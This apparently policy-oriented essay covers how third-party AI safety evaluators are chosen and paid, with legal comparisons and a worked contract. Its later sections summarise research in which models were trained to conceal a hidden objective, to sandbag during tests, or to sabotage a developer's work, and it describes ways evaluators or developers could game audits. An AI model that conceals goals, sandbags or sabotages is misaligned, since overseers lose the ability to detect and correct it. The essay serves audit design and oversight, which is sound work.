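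An assessor may publish its work only for non-commercial purposes, such as research and education, and only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. It must also leave out confidential information, which includes the contract terms and anything it discovered by using a non-public version of a model. Assessors often test early versions, so some of their results could stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

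OpenAI says its review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published reports after this review. But the excerpts neither limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse nor set a deadline for its decision.

### The pressure that a fixed fee leaves

A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable verdict on the current contract, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's future contracts would bring an evaluator $1 million in profit. The evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping the client after a mild report and a 70% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs it $200,000 in expected profit, even though the fee is the same for both. A ban on contingent fees would not remove this pressure, because a developer need not explain why it hired someone else. According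 to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so they could reconsider their evaluators about six times a year.

An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to the developer's models. OpenAI provides public-ready models by default and deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, some evaluators tested versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning. A research organisation may value that access more than a fee, and the developer can withdraw it as easily as it could withdraw a fee.

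Deadlines can change a report even if nobody disputes its conclusions. An evaluator with time for only half of its planned tests may truthfully report that it found nothing serious in that half. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass an evaluation by withholding what the evaluator needs.

Control over publication also lets a developer choose which honest reports to release. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 40% chance of judging a borderline model safe enough. A developer that commissions three reports then has a 78% chance of getting at least one favourable verdict, which it could publish while keeping the others confidential. A public register that listed each evaluation before it started would show if any reports were missing.

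### METR, Accenture and embedded evaluators

METR has avoided some of this pressure by relying on donations. In 2025 its policy was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and credits for using them. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore not take away the money for METR's salaries, but METR would lose the chance to test that developer's unreleased models.

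Anthropic has tried to solve the access problem by bringing evaluators inside. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full evaluation practice. In this arrangement, the developer commissions and pays the evaluator.

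Embedded evaluators can see internal tools and talk to staff, which makes it harder for a developer to present only its best evidence, but they still work on the developer's terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing findings, and they consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

Accenture is so large that it hardly needs the income from evaluations, but a large consultancy may have other business with the company it evaluates. A harsh report could then cost it far more than the evaluation fee. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They borrow this rule from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

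Payment rules cannot remove every source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often know each other and share beliefs about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with no financial interest in a developer could still overlook the same dangers that the developer's employees do.

### Valuable work that no count of findings captures

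Some of the most useful work produces no results that a buyer can count, so the buyer can't always counter these pressures by paying for countable results. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR examined the argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

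METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

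METR would have earned little for this review if it had been paid per flaw, because its main contribution was not a list of failures that Anthropic could reproduce and fix. If it had been paid for a favourable verdict, it would have earned the full fee for agreeing, whatever its reasons. But the reasons determine how long the verdict will hold. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, that assurance weakens as models become more capable.

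Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Few outsiders could afford to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI commissioned evaluators to criticise its methods over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A fee for each accepted recommendation would have encouraged the reviewers to suggest many small, easy changes instead of one that might have forced OpenAI to start again.

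### Credit ratings and financial audits

Companies in other industries have long paid the people who judge them. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to grade the securities they were selling. If one agency refused a top grade, the bank could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

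The crisis alone cannot show how much of the error came from the payment arrangement, since many people with no ratings to sell also misjudged the housing market. A better comparison comes from the 1970s, when Moody's was already charging bond issuers and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after the switch. The rise came in bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

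This kind of inflation would be harder to notice in AI evaluation. Investors can easily compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond, and they eventually learn which bonds default. AI evaluators seldom run the same tests on the same version of a model, and severe failures are too rare to show which evaluators were lenient.

Financial auditing has stricter rules on fees. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules, an accounting firm may not provide any service to an audit client for a contingent fee. The firm cannot, for example, give the client tax advice in return for a share of the tax saved.

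The accounting profession already banned contingent fees for audits when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Financial auditing therefore needed other protections besides the ban on contingent fees.

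### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search for these summaries at 391 employers, and they found only 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, interprets the law narrowly or is ignoring it.

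The city's rules on auditors' independence could do little good when no audit took place. Laws for the largest AI developers can mostly avoid this problem by using thresholds that are easy to check, such as annual revenue.

### What new laws and agreements require

The newest American agreement is a voluntary accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with the White House in September 2026. They have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but set no date for the auditors to finish. They also aim to have independent board members meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating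 ambition*.

Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the law's most significant departure from the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

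California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the final text, under which a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive. An AI Frontiers essay, which reported that the bill had failed, describes an earlier version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

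*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a national scheme requiring both a yearly audit and continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO). The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

| Measure | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Rule on fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | The company | None among the published commitments |
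| Illinois law | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results |
| FRONTIER Act: audit | Yes, every year | The developer | Same as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Yes, for the largest developers, with reports at least every six months | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | Left to later regulations on conflicts of interest |
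| California's SB 813 | No | The party that wants an assessment | An IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on its results |

Connecticut has a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers notes that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO in schemes like this. In Connecticut, a developer that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. That result could be worth far more to the developer than the evaluation costs, which would give it a strong reason to look for a lenient IVO.

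The bans on contingent fees probably forbid more than payment for a favourable verdict. A bonus for each flaw found also depends on the results, so an Illinois developer could not add one to its yearly audit. The ban might even cover pay for accuracy, since a bonus for matching a back-check would depend partly on the auditor's results. A court might read the law more narrowly, but a cautious developer would keep any such bonus out of the audit contract. The Illinois ban applies to payments by developers, so it would not obviously prevent a government from rewarding accuracy.

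The laws also differ in who sees the findings. In Illinois, the auditor reports to the developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state also receives only a redacted copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not keep a harsh report from the regulator. The developer could redact the public copy, but officials could ask the department to review a redaction they thought excessive.

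What the auditor checks also matters. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with a modest framework could pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would also have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

### A licence that depends on the outcome

The FRONTIER Act leaves IVOs' fees to later regulations, but it would give them a financial stake in being right. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. It could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

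This resembles the "vigilant" pay in Bova and colleagues' model, which also penalises misses, and it would likewise tempt an IVO to report every weakness it can imagine, for fear of losing its licence. But developers would still choose among the licensed IVOs, so the fear of losing clients would push an IVO to give too few warnings. The two pressures would lead to accurate reports only by coincidence.

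The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only three IVOs had the skills to assess the largest developers, because revoking one would leave a third of the market's expertise unused. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence would be the main thing they stood to lose.

The regulator could, however, order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, without waiting for a catastrophe. If it did this for a random sample of reports, the checks would be close to Gujarat's back-checks. The bill allows such checks but does not require them.

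### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing evaluators at all. A law would compel companies to pay into a common fund, with higher fees for complicated assessments and major changes to a model. An independent administrator would then run each assignment in the following way:

- Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
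- A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise or security, then compares the costs of the rest. Where several evaluators qualify, it may rotate the work among them.
- The company can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but for no other reason.
- The administrator pays at agreed milestones if certified staff did the work and either followed the plan or justified any changes.

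The administrator would not need to see the findings, so it could not reward an evaluator for them. Kalkar and colleagues reject a bonus for finding failures. Once the fund stops developers from choosing their evaluators, evaluators have less reason to please them, so the bonus would have less leniency to offset and would mainly encourage doubtful findings of the kind that Medicare's auditors had reason to report.

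Evaluators would instead get more assignments by doing good work. A separate oversight body would inspect random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense, and would get no new assignments after serious or repeated failures. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding simulated cases among an evaluator's ordinary work, which would serve the same purpose as planted faults.

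The trial in Gujarat supports the general approach, since auditors reported more truthfully when a central pool paid them and the companies they audited did not choose them. The institutions Kalkar and colleagues offer as models are less direct precedents. The board that oversees US financial auditors collects compulsory fees from companies, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration, but government employees do the reviews. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay, but only for individual reviews, not for a whole industry.

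The shortage of specialised evaluators would limit how much a committee could rotate the work, just as it would limit random assignment. The proposed fund would set aside grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators, which might help after a few years. Until then, the fund could at least stop a developer from threatening to end its contract with a field's only qualified evaluator.

Evaluators would also have a reason to please the administrator. An administrator with political loyalties could favour evaluators who share them or avoid those who cause trouble. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this with fixed terms for committee members, published rules and yearly financial audits, and they would give neither companies nor evaluators a vote. These safeguards would not make the administrator neutral, but it would gain much less than a developer if a particular model were approved.

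A detailed plan can hold up an evaluator who finds something unexpected. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, for example, took six days instead of two. Under the proposal, the oversight body would have to review such a change in scope or budget, which could take longer than the extra work. The fund would therefore keep a reserve for incidents, repeat tests and checks of disputed findings, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. In an emergency, someone would still need the authority to release the money quickly.

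The cost should be manageable. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A levy of 0.5% of that minimum would raise about $17 million a year from each developer. Building the institutions would be harder. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary bodies do not exist or have no authority over AI evaluation. None of the measures in the table would create such a fund.

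### A voluntary industry fund

Developers could create a common fund without waiting for a law. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep content. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract, so Meta cannot by itself dismiss a member whose decision it dislikes.

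But the board still depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low. In a six-year commitment, a threat to stop paying is weak at first but becomes strong by the final year. An AI fund could reduce this pressure if developers topped it up every year so that it always held enough for the next five years.

Getting developers to join the fund is harder. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on factory safety, pay for its work on a sliding scale, but no brand has to sign. An AI developer that expected a bad evaluation could likewise refuse to join the fund or leave it. A voluntary fund would therefore work best for developers that already want credible evaluations. A later law could also build on the fund, which would already be operating.

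### Insurers as buyers

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if a model caused harm, so it would want an accurate assessment before setting the premium and would have no reason to hire a lenient evaluator.

Insurance would also move the risk of rare disasters to a company better able to bear it. In the earlier example, halving a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a severe incident was worth only $2,500 to an evaluator with a $1 million bonus for a safe year. It would be worth $2.5 million a year to an insurer that had to pay out $1 billion for such an incident. The insurer could pay a generous flat fee for a thorough search, and the evaluator's income would not depend on what it found or on whether a disaster happened.

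LawAI, a research organisation, adds that an insurer may care about harms that its client ignores. The owner of a fire-resistant house gains nothing from the protection it gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers might fund research on a weakness that all their models share, even though no single developer would want to pay for research that helps its competitors.

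The insurer has no financial stake in harm beyond the policy limit, though. If the incident in the example would cause $20 billion of harm, halving its probability would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the insurer. An insurer might also collect premiums for decades before a disaster, so its managers could profit from careless pricing and leave before the claim arrived. Regulators would have to make sure that the insurer held enough capital to pay.

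CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* questions whether insurers can judge AI risks. Insurers cannot see which models their clients use, how clients manage those models or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and by then insurers had learned to price the risk but had done little to reduce it and had not developed a way to verify their clients' security.

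This objection is strongest for insurers that cover thousands of ordinary businesses. An insurer of frontier developers would have few clients and could refuse to issue a policy until its chosen evaluator had full access. If insurance were compulsory, the developer would have to agree or find another insurer.

A developer required to buy insurance might not find an insurer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that large insurers including AIG and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, explained that AI is too much of a "black box". If no insurer would cover frontier models, making insurance compulsory would either halt their development or force the government to provide the insurance. The government, rather than an insurer, would then need an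 accurate evaluation.

### Government evaluators

Government staff such as those at the UK AI Security Institute receive their salaries whether or not a developer likes their findings, and they don't depend on the developer to renew a contract. They can also use classified information about weapons or cyber-attacks that a private evaluator might never see.

Government evaluators may still need the developer's goodwill, because where no law compels access, a company can give them less time or a less capable version of its model. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries. Kalkar and colleagues suggest shielding the body that licenses evaluators from political change, budget restrictions and government pay limits. Those problems would be at least as serious for a public laboratory that had to employ dozens of specialists.

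A government can have its own reasons to prefer a favourable report. It may want its country's AI industry to grow quickly, or its armed forces may already use the model. Publishing the methods and results would help outsiders notice political interference, but much of the evaluation work on weapons would have to stay secret.

A small public team could repeat a random tenth of private evaluators' work and order further tests where the results differed, so governments would not have to carry out every evaluation themselves. The team would need the legal power to obtain the same version of the model and the same access as the original evaluator. Otherwise, a developer could blame any disagreement on the different conditions.

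## A contract for an AI evaluation, worked through

A buyer could combine several of the terms discussed so far in one contract. Suppose a public fund, financed by AI developers, offers $1 million for a ten-week evaluation of a new model before its release. The fund is the buyer because a law like Illinois's might bar a developer from rewarding its own auditor for accuracy. The contract's figures are invented for illustration.

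| Part of the fee | Amount | When the fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Secure test environment | $100,000 | When an independent engineer approves it |
| Automated tests | $100,000 | When the evaluator delivers results and full records |
| Ten hard tests | $300,000 | $15,000 for each of the first five completed, $45,000 for each of the last five |
| Open-ended search | $200,000 | In equal weekly payments |
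| Final report | $50,000 | On delivery, whatever it concludes |
| Accuracy pay | up to $100,000 | After back-checks and a search for planted faults |
| Holdback | $150,000 | Six months after the report, unless checks show that the evaluator left out work it claimed to have done |

Three-quarters of the money pays for work done, and none of it depends on whether the model turns out to be safe.

### The main terms

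**Assignment.** The fund chooses at random among the evaluators with the necessary skills. The developer can object to a conflict of interest but cannot propose a replacement. If only one evaluator is qualified, the fund hires it.

**Test plan.** Before testing starts, the evaluator and the fund agree on the model version, the questions to answer, the number of runs, the computing budget and the software that will grade the model's responses. Every run counts, including abandoned ones. The plan also lists what the evaluator will not examine. Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the version, uses and safeguards that the evaluator assessed, so an updated model would need a new assessment.

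Evaluators sometimes find something nobody planned for, so the contract lets the evaluator move up to a tenth of its hours to a new question without permission, as long as it records the reason.

**Minimum effort.** The contract sets a minimum number of staff days and a minimum computing budget for each hard test, such as a search for slow sabotage by an AI agent. These minimums make it harder for the evaluator to neglect the hard tests (known as "parking"), though they can't guarantee careful thought. The evaluator will probably do the cheapest tests first, so the contract pays triple the price for the last five.

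**Open-ended search.** The fund pays the evaluator a flat fee, in weekly installments, to search for unknown dangers, because it has no good way to count the results. The payments stop if the evaluator moves the search team to other work.

**Publication.** The evaluator may publish its report 30 days after delivering it. The developer can ask the fund to remove details that would help an attacker, but it cannot block the rest. The report must disclose who chose the evaluator, how much it earned and what access it had.

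Evaluation reports seldom include this information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed various details. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information on selection and pay.

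### Back-checks on failure rates

Half of the accuracy pay depends on the automated tests. Suppose the evaluator measures 25 failure rates, such as how often the model gives dangerous answers to a certain kind of question. After the evaluator submits its figures, a second team remeasures five of them, chosen at random. The evaluator earns $10,000 for each figure that is close enough to the second team's.

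The margin for "close enough" has to allow for chance. If the true rate is 10% and both teams use 1,000 prompts, their results will usually differ by no more than 2.6 percentage points. With 100 prompts each, the margin would have to be 8.3 points, which could hide a large error. The contract therefore requires at least 1,000 prompts for each rate.

The two teams could also disagree because they grade responses differently. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming tools, gives an example in which a model refused an attack but a keyword-matching grader counted the attack as successful. A language-model grader recognised the refusal. Replacing the graders for the disputed kinds of attack and adding a verification step raised the tools' reliability from 72% to 89%.

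The second team should therefore regrade some of the evaluator's saved responses as well as run new prompts. If the two teams grade the same responses differently, the problem is the grading, and the evaluator should not lose money for using the software the fund approved.

### Experiments with planted faults

Back-checks cannot reveal a danger that both teams missed, but planted faults can, because the people who planted them know what the evaluator should have found.

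In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could find a hidden objective in one of its models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the company trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of following people's preferences. Reward models are software that rates an AI system's responses during training. Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, and taught the model about them. It then trained the model to conceal its objective. The project took several months.

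Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and failed. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access precisely, but an evaluator should have the same access to models with planted faults as it has to the real one, because otherwise its detection rate would measure its performance on a different task.

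People cannot repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when many agents searched in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used this test while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

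In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of faults. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 models, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The rate was 58.0% with the best additional tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of text. The scoring was generous because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models would probably do better.

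An evaluator that flags every model will catch all the faulty ones, so a fair test also needs harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds. One team trained two models to sandbag, which means hiding an ability during a test, and gave three others harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart. It missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it got two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

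Other faults are much easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind trial at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. An experienced researcher working with an automated agent needed only two hours to identify three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, but the agent's summary and scores still revealed only one of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the agent's most suspicious transcripts.

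Results therefore ranged from one model in five to all five, depending on the fault and the search. A contract that required an evaluator to find, say, 80% of planted faults would mostly reward or punish the evaluator for how hard the faults were to find.

### Paying for honest probabilities

The fund can instead pay for how well the evaluator judges each model. Suppose it prepares ten altered copies of the new model. Four have a planted fault, and six have harmless oddities, but the evaluator does not know how many there are of each. For every copy, it states the probability of a fault. The payment is $5,000 − $20,000 × error², where the error is the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a fault, 0 for none):

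| Stated probability of a fault | Payment if there is a fault | Payment if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | −$15,000 |
| 70% | $3,200 | −$4,800 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | −$11,200 | $4,800 |

An evaluator can expect to earn the most by reporting its true confidence. If it is 70% sure of a fault and says so, its expected payment is 0.7 × $3,200 − 0.3 × $4,800 = $800. If it instead claims to be certain, it can expect to lose $1,000, and if it says 50%, it earns nothing.

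The fund adds up the ten payments and pays the total, or nothing if the total is negative. An evaluator that declared all ten copies faulty would therefore earn nothing. False alarms reduce the evaluator's pay here, whereas under vigilant pay only misses do. Squaring the errors also stops them from cancelling each other out, which they could do in Gujarat.

However, an evaluator might assign its best people to the copies and leave the real model to junior staff. The fund could prevent this by mixing the real model in with the ten copies without identifying it, but a thorough search of eleven models would cost far more than $200,000. Only $50,000 is at stake on the copies, and it would be cheaper to require the same named staff to work on the copies and the real model.

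### How planted faults can mislead

**Planting a behaviour leaves traces.** Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this training changes the model's internal signals even on unrelated text. An AI agent that compared those signals before and after the training was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

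An evaluator under this contract has the original model, so it could make the same comparison. It would find the planted faults quickly but learn little about faults in the original, which has no earlier version to compare it with. In the study, mixing unrelated material into the extra training mostly removed the traces, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. The harmless copies should also receive extra training, so that a difference from the original does not itself reveal a fault.

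**The planting method affects the score.** In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained each of three harmless habits, including a fixation on submarines in military conversations, into small models in seven ways. They made sure that the versions displayed each habit about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the habits much more easily in some versions than in others. The habits were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise.

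*AuditBench* shows a similar pattern. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained with one combination of methods, but 22.2% on models trained with another. The fund should therefore plant faults in several ways and compare evaluators only on the same set. It should not publish a detection rate as if it applied to real faults.

**An apparent false alarm may be correct.** The copies inherit any real faults in the original model, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agents could find problems that nobody had planted. An evaluator should not lose $15,000 for reporting a real danger in a "harmless" copy, so the fund has to investigate unexpected findings before it calculates the payment.

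**The source of the faults can favour one evaluator.** *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compared tools that look for security flaws in software. AI models helped to plant the flaws, and models from the same families later searched for them. Nobody had recorded which model planted which flaws, so the researchers could not test whether the family link gave those models an advantage. One product that used models from these families came last in its group, which suggests that any advantage was small. An evaluator's own staff or tools should still have no part in planting the faults.

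**The answers must stay secret.** *CrossAudit* (2026) describes a trial with 43 planted defects in which the researchers meant to hide the answers. At the start, they published a digital fingerprint of the answer key so that others could check that the key didn't change later. But anyone could work out the answers from the public program that had generated the defects, so the researchers withdrew their claim that the trial was blind. The fund should publish only the fingerprint and keep both the answer key and the program private.

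Secrecy also makes planted faults expensive, because the fund needs new ones once evaluators have seen the answers. The fund can spread the cost by giving the same copies to several evaluators before revealing any results.

### How large the penalty must be

Accuracy pay does little to stop an evaluator from skipping the slow parts of the hard tests and reporting the work as complete. Suppose skipping them would save the evaluator $100,000, and the fund has a 20% chance of checking those parts. An evaluator that cares only about money will do them if 20% of the penalty is more than $100,000, so the penalty must exceed $500,000.

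A $100,000 holdback therefore fails. The expected loss is only $20,000, which leaves the evaluator $80,000 better off on average. The fund could change the terms in several ways:

| Terms | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 holdback | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Twice as much checking | 40% | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Checking everything | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
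| Larger stake | 20% | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| $100,000 holdback and loss of licence | 20% | $550,000 | $110,000 |

More checking would not make the small holdback sufficient, because an evaluator that was certain to be caught would still break even. The larger stake is sufficient in theory, but few small evaluators could risk $600,000 on a $1 million contract.

Losing its licence would cost an evaluator $450,000 if it expected to earn $90,000 a year in profit over the next five years. The threat of this loss requires no deposit, so it is easier on small organisations. But it is weakest for evaluators that barely make a profit or plan to leave the business, and they may also be the most tempted to save money.

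**Checking separate tests.** The fund can do better by dividing the work into parts it can check separately. Suppose the evaluator could save $10,000 by cutting corners on each of the ten hard tests, and the fund will check two of them at random. If the evaluator cuts corners on all ten, the fund is certain to check work it skipped. If the evaluator loses the whole holdback when the fund discovers any skipped work, a holdback of slightly more than $100,000 is enough to make cutting corners unprofitable.

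Checks are imperfect, so the contract holds back $150,000. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing the missing work, an evaluator that cuts corners on all ten tests has a 75% chance of being caught. It would save $100,000 and expect to lose $112,500. If it cuts corners on just one test, it saves $10,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught, for an expected loss of $15,000. At the same rate of checking, a penalty of less than a third of the $500,000 is therefore enough, provided the evaluator does not know which tests the fund will check.

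**Protecting honest evaluators.** The fund could also accuse an evaluator wrongly. If each check has a 1% chance of a false accusation, an honest evaluator that completes 20 contracts has about a 33% chance of facing at least one. Many small organisations could survive losing $150,000 once, but losing $600,000 or a licence might close them. Large consultancies could absorb such a loss, so severe penalties would favour them over smaller evaluators that may be more skilled.

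The evaluator should therefore lose the holdback only if staff and computing records show that it did not do the work, not merely because a second team reached a different conclusion. The evaluator should also be able to appeal to someone outside the fund.

**Limiting the stake.** Since checks are expensive, the fund might make them rarer and raise the stake to compensate. With a 2% chance of a check, the penalty in the original example would have to exceed $5 million. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result in *Clause for Concern*. In their model, a buyer can pay for a second opinion on a contractor's work. The buyer can always save money by checking less often and promising a larger payment when a check goes well, so there is no best contract.

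One of their remedies is a rule that a contractor can never earn more after a check than without one. The holdback follows this rule, because an evaluator that passes a check on a hard test keeps its fee but earns nothing extra.

### How an evaluator could game the contract

**Choosing easy tests.** The evaluator earns the full fee only if it completes all ten hard tests, so it cannot just skip the expensive ones. But it could propose easy tests when the two sides write the plan, perhaps because it already owns the software for them. A fund with little expertise might not notice, so it could pay a second evaluator a flat fee to criticise the plan before anyone signs it.

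The contract does not pay per finding, so the evaluator earns nothing extra by reporting one jailbreak as thirty. But the evaluator may still want a long list to impress future clients, so the report should group findings by cause and count two failures as one if the same repair would fix both.

**Inflating severity.** The fee does not depend on severity either, but an evaluator may still exaggerate it because an alarming report attracts attention. The evaluator must therefore support each rating with facts that others can check, such as how often an attack works, how long it takes and what expertise it requires. For example, a "critical" rating might rest on the claim that an attack works in eight out of ten attempts after two days of preparation, which a second team can test.

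**Hedging.** An evaluator could protect its reputation by listing every possible danger without committing to any of them. The ten guesses allowed in *AuditBench* show how much a long list can help. The contract limits the report to one answer for each question in the plan: yes, no or insufficient evidence. If the evaluator answers yes or no, it must give a probability. If it answers insufficient evidence, it must state what further evidence it would need.

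The probability rule does not remove this problem for the real model, because nobody can look up whether it has a hidden fault. The evaluator therefore earns money for honest probabilities only on the altered copies, although the answer for the real model matters most. The fund has to hope that the evaluator uses the same judgement for both.

### How the developer could game the audit

Even an honest evaluator can produce a misleading report if the developer controls what it sees. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports on its AI system 12 times while an auditor checks some of the reports. The company could use several tactics:

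- report old figures to delay bad news
- calculate five plausible figures and submit the best
- use a smaller sample when results are poor, so that the auditor has to allow a larger margin of error
- report honestly when it expects a check and exaggerate the rest of the time

Choosing the best of five figures raised the reported score by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed the third tactic. The last tactic defeated every auditing schedule in the simulation, including one that added checks after a suspicious result, because the company knew the planned dates in advance. Burnat and Davidson note that secret random dates would remove this certainty. The simulation shows which tactics could work but doesn't measure how often real companies use them.

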